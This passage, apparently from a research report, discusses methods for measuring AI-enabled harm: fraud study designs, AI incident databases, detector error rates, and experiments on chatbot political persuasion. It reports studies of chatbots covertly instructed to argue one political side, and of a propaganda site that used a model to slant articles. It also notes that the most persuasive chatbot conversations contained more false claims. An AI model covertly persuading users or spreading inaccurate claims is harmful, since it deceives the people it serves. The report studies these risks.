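Testing false dates can show that a series often jumps, but not why it jumped on the date of interest. A negative control can help explain that jump. The previous section suggested cheque thefts as a control for email fraud. For AbuseIPDB, investigators could separate phishing, which AI text might improve, from the repeated password-guessing that programs already automated before ChatGPT. If more contributors joined the site, reports of both should rise.

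Suppose phishing reports rise by 24% and password-guessing reports by 20%. Dividing 1.24 by 1.20 gives 1.03, which leaves about a 3% increase in phishing that AI could explain. This calculation assumes that the new contributors report both kinds of attack in the usual proportions. It also assumes that AI has no effect on password-guessing, which becomes less plausible as AI agents take over more of an attacker's work. If AI raised both, the calculation would understate its effect.

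For cryptocurrency scams in late 2022, the control would have to be something that FTX's collapse also affected. Ordinary card fraud would be a poor choice, because the collapse probably had little effect on it. Reports of coins stolen through software flaws might be better, since they come from the same worried public and ChatGPT was less likely to have helped the thieves at the time.

### Designing the study as if it were a trial

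Many errors in observational studies come from vague questions. To emulate a target trial, investigators describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then reproduce each part as closely as possible with observational data. They have to specify who is eligible, what each group does, when follow-up starts and how long it lasts, and which outcome they will measure.

Parikh and colleagues sketch a study of chatbots and depression that has most of these parts. The investigators would recruit 13- to 17-year-olds with no previous diagnosis of depression and measure their chatbot use over 12 months from their own reports and app logs. They would record who developed a depressive episode, judged by a diagnosis or a score of at least 11 on a standard questionnaire, and adjust for earlier mental health, family circumstances, social media use and friendships. The chatbot might still change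 during the year, which would complicate the results. Time spent with it would also replace other activities, so a harmful effect could come from the chatbot or from what the teenager had stopped doing.

If police seized the records of 200 fraud gangs, investigators could use them to imitate a randomised trial. The ideal trial would take gangs that had never used AI, give a random half of them a model, and count the victims of both halves over the next six months. For each month in the records, investigators would compare gangs that had just started using AI with gangs that had not yet used it but had similar recent takings, size and methods. They would count both groups' victims from that month onward.

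Fixing the starting point prevents an easily missed error. Suppose an analyst instead compares gangs that used AI for at least six months with all other gangs. Every gang in the AI group must have avoided arrest for those six months, while the comparison group includes gangs that police caught in their second week. The AI users would look more successful even if the model were useless. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias because members of one group cannot, by definition, have died during part of the study.

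A target trial does not remove confounding. Gangs that start using AI in a given month may also have just hired someone clever, and if the records don't mention the hire, no adjustment can account for this. Police also seize records only from gangs they catch, so the results might not apply to other gangs.

### Combining studies whose errors differ

Triangulation is useful here too, because every design has a weakness. It is more informative if investigators predict the direction of each study's likely error before seeing the results. Suppose a before-and-after study finds that AI raised fraud by 24%, which is probably too high because reporting also grew. A comparison between languages finds 5%, which is probably too low because criminals also use AI on the comparison group. If both predictions are right, the true effect lies between 5% and 24%. If both errors had inflated the estimates,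 the true effect could be zero, and agreement between the studies would be much weaker evidence of an effect.

Data from the weeks after ChatGPT's release allow a crude version of this test. *ChatGPT lets scammers craft emails that are so convincing* (Kahn, 2023) reports that the security company Darktrace saw little change in the total number of attempted attacks on its customers in the month after ChatGPT reached a million users. Another security company, Abnormal, had seen no increase in fraud using compromised business email. Neither company's customers represent the whole internet, and a month is a short time. But the companies' data don't depend on how many people contribute to a public website, and companies that sell protection have little reason to play down a threat.

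Darktrace did find that the share of phishing emails with malicious links fell from 22% to 14%, and that the emails' average linguistic complexity rose by 17%. The company suspected that criminals had begun using ChatGPT to write messages persuasive enough to work without a link. If so, AI may have changed the method of attack before it changed the number of attacks, which would be displacement unless the new emails deceived more people. Overall, the evidence makes it doubtful that ChatGPT caused an immediate 24% jump in attacks, but it is compatible with a smaller or later effect.

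### When no unexposed group remains

All of these comparisons become harder when one person's use of AI affects other people, because standard methods assume that each person's outcome depends only on their own exposure. Epidemiologists call these effects on others interference. In vaccine studies, for example, vaccinated people protect their unvaccinated neighbours, which makes the vaccine look less effective than it is. Parikh and colleagues describe a similar process on social media, where one person's interactions with an algorithm can change what their friends see.

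Interference can push an estimate in either direction. Suppose 100 people a month fall for scams in each of two countries, and criminals gain a model that works only in the first country's language. Victims in the first country rise to 150. If part of that rise comes from gangs moving over from the second country, victims there might fall to 80. Difference-in-differences would give 70 extra victims (50 plus 20), although the total across both countries rose by only 30. If the gangs instead use their profits to expand in the second country, and victims there rise to 130, the method gives 20 extra victims when the true figure is 80.

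Investigators can reduce the problem by comparing larger units. If scammers move between banks but rarely between countries, comparing countries instead of banks will capture most of the movement, though the sample will be smaller. Some exposures still cross every border. Parikh and colleagues point out that a single model update can change the exposure of millions of people at once, wherever they live.

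People without any exposure are also becoming rarer and less typical. Parikh and colleagues analyse a nationally representative survey in which 57% of US adults used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among adults without a high school diploma, 73% rarely or never used it, compared with 41% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. A study that compared users with non-users would therefore partly be comparing levels of education. Even non-users are exposed indirectly, as described in the previous section.

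Designs that compare more AI with less, or one version with another, can survive the loss of an unexposed group.

| Design | Comparison it needs | Once almost everyone is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before and after AI first arrived | A period without AI | Possible only with data from before AI spread |
| Difference-in-differences | Groups whose access changes at different times | Works for new models and bans, but measures only the effect of that change |
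| Negative control outcome | A harm that AI cannot affect | Works for as long as such harms exist |
| Heavier and lighter use | Groups with different amounts of exposure | Works if real differences remain and errors in detecting AI do not blur them |
| Sudden loss of access | The same people just before and during an outage | Works, but people may be worse off than if they had never had AI |

None of the last four designs measures the total effect of AI. If a new model raises fraud by 5% over the previous one, investigators who compare the two will find only that 5%, even if AI had already raised fraud by 50%. Adding up the effects of successive models could recover part of the total, but only if investigators studied every important change. Studies of outages can instead overstate the effect. A company whose staff have forgotten how to check invoices by hand may lose more money during an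 outage than it did before it used AI, and an analyst could mistake the extra loss for a lasting benefit of the software.

Investigators can measure interference by varying the share of people exposed. A bank could give an AI system that warns about suspicious payments to 10% of customers in some towns, 50% in others and 90% in the rest, choosing both the towns and the customers at random. Comparing customers within a town would show how much the warnings help those who receive them. Investigators could also compare customers without warnings across towns to see whether scammers turn to them as the others become harder to deceive. The same design would suit the release of a new chatbot feature that might accidentally harm its users or the people around them, but it would be unethical to give AI to criminals in this way.

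## Measuring AI use and counting harm

All the designs in the previous section need a measure of harm and a measure of exposure to AI, because a count of harms can mislead without a measure of exposure. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of self-driving cars in the United States. Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, a rise of 90%. But the cars drove about 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so crashes per mile fell by about 42%. Even in this example, the mileage is partly guesswork, because the 2025 figure is extrapolated from milestones that the industry chose to announce.

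AI misuse is hard to measure because most failed attempts leave no record and AI companies rarely publish how many people use a product for a given purpose. Public data on AI harm therefore consist mostly of incident counts, most of which come from news reports.

### How incident databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, collects cases of "alleged harm or near harm" in which an AI system is implicated. Contributors submit published reports, mostly news articles, and editors group those about the same event. The copy that Richards, Benn and Zilka downloaded on 10 March 2025 for *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) held 962 incidents from 4,743 reports. Incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, and the database's *Large language model developers* page now lists incident 1783.

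Some of that growth reflects what the editors decided to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports 148 new incidents from May to July 2026, up from the 108 Atherton counted from November to January. After seeing reports of AI-made videos around an election in Kosovo, Atherton searched the local press for earlier cases. As a result, 14 of the 25 new incidents classed as political influence operations concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

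The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor works. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and clusters those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm has occurred), hazards (harm could plausibly occur) and news that is neither. The monitor groups articles for only four days after an event, so a later article about the same case may become a new entry. In November 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 18,935 incidents and hazards.

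The count depends heavily on the source. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor and only 47 from the AI Incident Database.

It is also unclear what one entry represents. The OECD entry *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* is about a research paper's estimate that AI wrote most spam. The language model labelled it an incident because of "realized harm", but the entry names no victim, loss or particular event. The share of spam that AI writes measures exposure, but this entry adds one to the count of harms.

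Mengesha and colleagues ran into both problems when they searched for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor returned eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Removing duplicates and general articles left one case for 2024 and three for 2025. The AI Incident Database returned only 12 entries for 2025, but a language model counted between 10,014 and 110,025 harms in them. Nearly all of these harms came from two entries, one of them about a statistic published by OpenAI.

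### What a rising count can mean

The number of recorded incidents is a product of three things:

recorded incidents = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms recorded

Suppose the use of a chatbot doubles, harms per use fall by a quarter, and journalists become twice as likely to report each harm. The number of reported harms triples (2 × 0.75 × 2), although the chatbot has become safer to use.

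The share of harms that a database records can change quickly because each case must pass several filters. Mengesha and colleagues list six: someone must detect the harm, attribute it to AI, record it and disclose it, and the report must then be picked up by the database and judged to be within scope. If 70% of the cases that reach each filter pass it, the database records about 12% of all cases. If 80% pass each filter, the database records about 26%, so the count more than doubles with no change in harm.

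The OECD tries to allow for media attention by dividing the number of incidents by the number of AI-related events in the news. It told a conference in January that incidents were rising but this proportion was stable (OECD, 2026), and by November it reported on the monitor's website that the proportion had fallen. The proportion can fall without AI causing less harm per use, for example if newspapers print more stories about AI companies' share prices.

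Readers can easily mistake these records for measurements. In February 2026, the database's blog called deepfake-enabled fraud "a default business model", and four days later a *Guardian* headline cited a "study" for the news that such fraud was "taking place on an industrial scale" (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

### Methods from disease surveillance

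Public health agencies also work with late and incomplete reports, and Abraham's and Mengesha's groups have both adapted the agencies' methods to AI. The two groups' work is not independent of each other, because they share three members, including Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database.

Abraham and colleagues make three adjustments to the database's monthly counts. They correct for reporting delay by estimating how many of a month's incidents are still missing. If editors have usually recorded only a fifth of a month's incidents by this stage, the method multiplies the count by five. They then fit a regression that accounts for exposure and media attention. In simplified form:

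log(expected incidents) = log(exposure) + trend over time + effect of media attention

The log(exposure) term, called an offset, makes expected incidents double whenever exposure doubles, so the rest of the equation describes incidents per unit of exposure.

The result depends on how exposure is measured. In a study of 296 deepfake incidents from 2017 to 2025, Abraham and colleagues measured exposure by the number of stars (a kind of bookmark) that programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, with less weight for older stars. They measured media attention by Google searches for "deepfake". Raw incident counts surged in 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months.

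Dividing incidents by the tools' stars gives weak evidence about harm per deepfake, because a star shows that a programmer is interested in a tool, not that a scammer has used it. From February to September 2025 the database recorded more incidents per month than in any earlier period, yet the adjusted figure was close to its long-run average because the tools had gained so many stars. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether risk had fallen or stars had just grown faster than incidents. Their standard rules classified the years after March 2022 as "endemic mitigated", but they changed this to "endemic unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention was working.

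Self-driving cars are a rare case where the database can be checked against better records. Companies testing them in California must report every collision within ten days, and must also report the miles they drive. From January 2019 to February 2025, the correlation between monthly collisions and the database's monthly incidents was only 0.12, and allowing for delays raised it to at most 0.20. Abraham and colleagues also used each source to classify every month into one of six phases of risk. The two classifications agreed for 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

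The sources disagree partly because the database also includes crashes outside California and Teslas under human supervision. But the two counts sometimes moved in opposite directions. Cruise, a robotaxi company, suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, while incidents in the database rose slightly, a rise that Abraham and colleagues attribute to press coverage. An analyst with only the database might have concluded that the suspension increased incidents.

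Abraham and colleagues recommend that experts assign the phases, with the models as one input. To show how this could work, they used the database's reports to identify when companies entered and left California. But they assumed that no company makes its cars more dangerous over time, an assumption that an assessor cannot make when testing whether harm per mile has changed.

### Sorting trends instead of measuring them

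Mengesha and colleagues aim for less precision. They estimate harm and exposure in two periods and ask only which way each has moved.

| | Harm per unit of exposure falling | Harm per unit of exposure rising |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exposure rising | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Exposure falling | Receding | Concentrating |

If the data cannot support even this, they call the trend unclassifiable. Comparing periods cancels out a constant bias. A source that catches 5% of cases in both years gives the right trend, but one that catches 5% and then 10% shows a doubling even if the number of cases stayed the same.

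Their main example concerns US users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to all the main chatbots and estimated 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's tests of its models, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, and they classified the trend as mitigating. Allowing for uncertainty, they gave this classification a weight of 59%, with 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating.

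Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the failure rate in OpenAI's tests, so the fall from 60% to 33% comes entirely from those tests. OpenAI had chosen challenging conversations, so the failure rate in ordinary ones may have been lower. Other companies' chatbots may not have improved as much. The estimate also doesn't measure what users did after a bad response, so it doesn't show how many were harmed.

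The method worked less well for deliberate attacks. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend for deepfake investment scams or for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies. In the cyberattack data, breaches at large financial companies fell from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. Mengesha and colleagues suspected that the fall was mostly due to changes in which organisations contributed data.

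### Does recorded harm track capability?

*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, concludes from incident records that the risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities". CSET had studied more than 200 incidents in depth, and Hoffmann classified a random sample of 200. Failures of AI systems, such as errors and bias, contributed to 89 of these.

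The report's evidence is that many of the harms involved simple, single-purpose systems. For example, after Chicago's police installed software that detects gunfire from sound, officers responded more slowly to emergency calls because they were busy checking its alerts. The report gives no correlation coefficient.

A collection of incidents cannot show how risk varies with capability, because it leaves out the uses that caused no harm. Suppose there are 100 incidents in 10 million uses of simple systems, and 50 in 1 million uses of advanced ones. Simple systems account for two-thirds of the incidents, but each use of an advanced system is five times as likely to cause harm.

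Media selection probably biases the database against Hoffmann's conclusion. Hoffmann notes that journalists favour attention-grabbing stories, such as the misuse of generative AI, which should give capable models more than their share of entries. The difficulty of attributing harm to AI has the opposite effect. It is easy to see that a delivery robot has hit a bus shelter, but nobody may ever learn that a chatbot wrote the email used in a theft. If capable models cause more of the harm that people fail to trace to AI, the database will understate their share. Simple systems have also had many more years to cause incidents.

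Jiao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about children, linking harm more often to misuse, poor governance and the setting in which people used AI than to defects in the model. But their cases came from the same kinds of news-based sources, so the agreement adds little evidence. The records do show that weak systems can hurt people, which is a good reason not to screen for danger by computing power alone. To find out whether risk rises with capability, researchers would need the number of incidents per use for systems at several levels of capability.

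### Finding out whether AI was involved

Even a complete count of frauds would not show which ones used AI. Researchers often rely on detectors, programs that estimate whether a person or a model wrote a text. A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written texts that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it flags by mistake. If both are known, a standard formula from disease surveys corrects the result:

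true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 10% of emails, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%. The true share is (10 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 6.7%. Out of 1,000 emails, AI wrote about 67, and the detector catches 53 of them. It also flags 47 of the 933 that people wrote, so nearly half of the flagged emails are human work. Small changes in the false positive rate matter a great deal:

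| False positive rate | True share when the detector flags 10% |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 11.4% |
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 8% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 0% |

Researchers can estimate the false positive rate by running the detector on similar emails from before chatbots existed. Sensitivity is harder to estimate because criminals don't say which model they used or how much they edited its text. It can also change as new models are released. Suppose AI writes 20% of emails throughout and the false positive rate stays at 5%. If newer models cut the detector's sensitivity from 80% to 50%, the flagged share falls from 20% to 14%, and AI use seems to decline.

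These errors also distort comparisons between AI-written and human-written scams. In the example above, suppose 2% of AI-written emails succeed and 1% of human-written ones do. Because the flagged group contains so many human-written emails, it will succeed only 1.5 times as often as the unflagged group, not twice as often. Random errors like these usually make an effect look smaller.

Victims' beliefs can have the opposite effect, because their mistakes may depend on whether they lost money. People may find it less embarrassing to have been fooled by AI than by an ordinary liar. Suppose AI makes no difference to a scam's success, but 30% of people who lost money believe the scammer used it, compared with 15% of those who escaped. AI will seem to have multiplied the odds of a loss by 2.4. The FBI's tally of complaints that refer to AI could contain this kind of error. The correction formula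 would help only if someone had measured how often victims are right.

Investigators also guess whether AI was used. Many titles in the AI Incident Database describe an image or video as "purportedly" AI-generated. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attackers who target the financial sector now use AI in some way. This may be true, but it leaves almost no sophisticated attacks without AI for comparison.

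### What companies know

Companies hold records that would remove much of this guesswork. An AI company can see what users ask its models to do, so it doesn't need a detector to know that they used AI. A social media platform knows how many people saw a scam advertisement and how many clicked on it. A bank knows how much money moved in the frauds its customers report, and whether it recovered any.

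AI companies, platforms and banks each have only part of the evidence linking a prompt to a financial loss. If an AI company found that an account had used its model to write messages containing a certain phone number, a platform could count the people who received them, and a bank could look for payments from those people. Investigators could then compare these losses with those from similar messages written without AI. They would still miss criminals who run downloadable models on their own computers, since no AI company has logs of that use.

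Outside researchers mostly have to use what companies choose to publish. OpenAI presented some of its results on self-harm conversations only as graphs or relative changes, so Mengesha and colleagues had to make assumptions to recover the percentages. As of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, but it does not cover banks.

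Anthropic has shared data with Verizon, a telecommunications company that publishes a yearly report on data breaches. The data covered 793 users or groups whom Anthropic had confirmed as breaking its rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The typical one had sought help with about 15 attack techniques. This shows that a company can let outsiders analyse misuse without publishing users' conversations. But the data cover only those Anthropic caught, and don't show how many of their attacks succeeded.

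Monthly totals would already be a large improvement if companies kept the definition fixed and published their detectors' error rates. When an event is rare, even a small rate of false positives can make most flags wrong. For example, a system might flag 0.15% of users as showing signs of suicidal planning. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of the users who show no such signs, about two-thirds of the flagged users are false positives.

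## Misinformation and political persuasion

Researchers could use AI companies' records to measure how often people discuss politics with chatbots and whether the chatbots take sides. Without access to those records, they have mostly studied what happens once a persuasive conversation begins. Their experiments leave little doubt that AI can change political opinions, but provide much less evidence about how often this happens in ordinary life.

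Persuasion becomes a realised harm only when deception changes someone's beliefs or vote, for example if a chatbot makes false claims or hides that its owner has told it to take a side. An assessor therefore has to show both that AI changed people's minds and that it deceived them.

### What chatbots can do in experiments

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

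The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points on the rating scale compared with the control group. This does not mean that 11.8% of people changed sides. The researchers also measured what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
| --- | --- |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one of similar size | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (downloadable models only) | 2.3 |
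| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

Tailoring messages to each voter, which many people worry about, had the smallest effect. The number of checkable claims in a conversation mattered much more. Combining the most persuasive options gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who initially disagreed. About 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

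The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its share of false claims rose but its persuasiveness did not. A more truthful chatbot might therefore have changed as many opinions, and its users would have formed fewer false beliefs.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) later compared AI with skilled debaters and canvassers in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the canvassers came from a British fundraising firm. The most persuasive people in each group won prizes of up to £1,000.

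| Human persuader | Effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

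AI also increased how much people gave to charity. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions faded. In the *Science* experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the later study, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to detect. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

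If AI replaces a champion debater, it adds about 5 points immediately after the conversation. But no campaign can send one to every voter. If the voter would otherwise have had no conversation, AI adds the full effect of about 13 points.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people received the message. Outside an experiment, a voter has to come across a message and pay attention before it can change their mind. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, apply a two-step model from the political scientist John Zaller, in which people first receive a message and then accept or reject it. In simple terms:

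average change in opinion = share who receive the message × average change among those who receive it

Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with a three-minute video of a teacher, both arguing that illegal immigrants should pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Each raised the share of people in favour by about 13 percentage points immediately and 5 points about a month later. The chatbot ran on a 2024 model, so a newer model might be more persuasive.

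They then estimated the cost of persuading one voter. Showing an advert on YouTube costs about 5 cents per view. They assumed that a real advert has only 1% of the effect it has in an experiment, where people have to watch. An effect of 5 percentage points then becomes 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who see the advert. At 5 cents per view, that is about $100 per persuaded voter.

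The main cost of using chatbots to persuade voters is getting people to talk to them. Adverts placed through Meta, Facebook's parent company, produced conversations for $3.68 each. If one conversation in 20 changes a mind, each persuaded voter costs $74. Offering people $1 to take part reduced this to $53, and recruiting them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, reduced it to $48.

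These figures make chatbots look cheaper, but the comparison depends on a discount that Chen and colleagues applied only to adverts. They asked 12 experts how much of an advert's experimental effect would survive in the real world. The answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. Chen and colleagues used the 1% figure for adverts and assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect.

| Share of the experimental effect that survives | Cost per voter, adverts | Cost per voter, chatbots |
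| --- | --- | --- |
| Adverts 1%, chatbots 100% (the published estimate) | $100 | $48–$74 |
| Adverts 14%, chatbots 100% | $7 | $48–$74 |
| Adverts 14%, chatbots 14% | $7 | $340–$530 |

If the experts' median is used, adverts become much cheaper than chatbots. The effects measured for chatbots may need a smaller discount than those for adverts, since someone who answers an invitation to talk has chosen to engage. But people who take paid surveys may be easier to persuade than most voters, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

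Chatbots were also harder to use on a large scale. Of 8,253 people who saw the Meta advert offering payment, only 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. At that rate, showing the advert to 130 million Americans would persuade about 57,000.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

A company whose chatbot already has millions of users could secretly instruct it to favour one political side. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested the effect of this by building their own chatbot and recruiting 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota.

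Participants first used the chatbot for four weeks to become familiar with it. The researchers then randomly divided them into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it can come up in conversations about work or money.

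The table gives movement towards the side the chatbot argued for. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three-question index, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| The same index, on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Share taking the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

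The covert effect on the index is just distinguishable from zero, but the change of 1 percentage point is not.

Zaller's two steps help explain the difference. Covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall covert effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those who received the argument, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. Limited reach therefore cut the effect roughly in half, and weaker persuasion of those reached cut it by another factor of five. The covert arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

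Timing probably explains part of the gap too. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, but some people had last encountered the covert argument weeks earlier. If the open conversation's effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* experiments, it would fall to about 0.14 after a month. That would still be twice the estimated effect on people who received the covert argument.

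The experiment may overstate how often a chatbot could raise a political subject. Velez and colleagues paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had encountered the argument, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics for all participants. Even then, 40% of the group never encountered it.

But a determined company could do more than the researchers did, by training its model to persuade or having it argue more forcefully. This would increase the risk of discovery, since even the restrained version made people slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

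### A propaganda site that switched to AI

Velez and colleagues created their own covert campaign. The best evidence from a real campaign comes from DCWeekly, a fake American news site with links to Russia. For *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues collected 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023.

Until September 2023, its operators mostly copied articles word for word from other sites, such as that of the Russian broadcaster RT. On 20 September, they began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, many of them from Fox News or Russian state media. The date is unusually certain because the word-for-word copying stopped that day and one of the new articles included a note that GPT-3 had generated it. Other articles included the model's notes about its instructions, one of which was to criticise American support for Ukraine.

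Wack and colleagues had evidence of when DCWeekly switched to AI, whereas the earlier study of cybercrime after ChatGPT's release had no evidence of when criminals began using it. After the switch, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before AI. They used that period because output had fallen in the two months before the switch, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the rise. They could not rule out other changes at the site, such as new staff or more money.

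The articles also covered a wider range of topics. Copying articles was already quick, so AI may have helped the operators more by widening their choice of sources than by saving time. They could use it to translate Russian articles or slant mainstream ones the way they wanted.

To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, choosing ten from before the site began using AI and ten from after. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the article's main claim. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. People found the site about equally credible in both periods.

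The survey therefore provides no sign that AI made individual articles more persuasive. It also can't isolate the effect of AI rewriting, because the operators changed their sources at the same time. Wack and colleagues didn't measure how many people read the site or whether its readers changed their minds, so the extra articles may have persuaded nobody.

Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated one of the site's invented stories on social media. It claimed that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Wack and colleagues think the ordinary articles mainly made the site look real, so that readers would believe inventions like this one. To blame AI for the story's spread, an assessor would have to show that the site would have been less convincing with copied articles. The survey's results on credibility suggest it would not have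 been, although having more articles on more subjects may have made it more convincing.

Other campaigns have struggled to find readers. CyberScoop reports that a Russian campaign called Doppelganger experimented with AI, but that Meta's analysts found real users did little to spread its fake news sites. According to ISPR (2024), Josh Goldstein, whose earlier experiment on AI-written propaganda was the model for the DCWeekly survey, warned against assuming that a campaign works because it uses AI.

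### AI-made advertising in the 2026 midterms

Spending figures are easier to find than audience figures. Deck (2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*) reports that the $187 million was more than 3,000 times the amount spent in the 2024 US elections, and that 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. This implies that campaigns spent less than about $62,000 on such adverts in 2024, so almost any serious use of AI in 2026 would have produced a very large multiple.

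Researchers also cannot be sure how many adverts they have missed. For *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026), Wesleyan Media Project staff followed news coverage, searched for adverts with AI disclaimers and looked for AI-made images. The project's count rose from 33 in May to 164 in early September, and had reached 220 by mid-October, according to Greenwood's *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (2026). Some of the growth may reflect adverts that staff had overlooked.

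More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose their use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). In *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI-generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) attribute the lack of disclosure to a patchwork of state laws. Anyone who identified AI adverts by their disclaimers would therefore miss most of them, and would find more in states that require disclosure even if campaigns used AI equally everywhere.

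Even a perfect record of spending would not show the adverts' effect. Campaigns advertised long before AI, so without it, much of the $187 million would probably have gone to other adverts. If the AI adverts persuaded one voter for every $100, as in the published estimate by Chen and colleagues, they persuaded 1.87 million people. AI's contribution is that number minus the number of people the same money would have persuaded if spent on adverts made without AI. The difference would be 170,000 if those adverts would have persuaded 1.7 million people, and zero if they would have persuaded 1.87 million.

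AI could also lower the number. The polling blog FiftyPlusOne, in *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, warns that such adverts may backfire because Americans distrust AI. But cheaper production could leave campaigns more money for airtime. An assessor would also have to separate deceptive adverts from the rest, because uses range from animated satire to sophisticated deepfakes, according to The Texas Tribune.

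### Multiplying exposure by effect

Research on vaccines suggests how to turn exposure data into an estimate of harm. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen and colleagues combined the number of people who saw each item with experimental evidence about how much such items lower people's intention to get vaccinated. In simplified form:

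total effect = number of people who see an item × average effect of seeing it

Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view than misleading posts without a flag. But the unflagged posts reached far more people and caused more vaccine scepticism in total, according to MIT Sloan's (2024) summary of the study.

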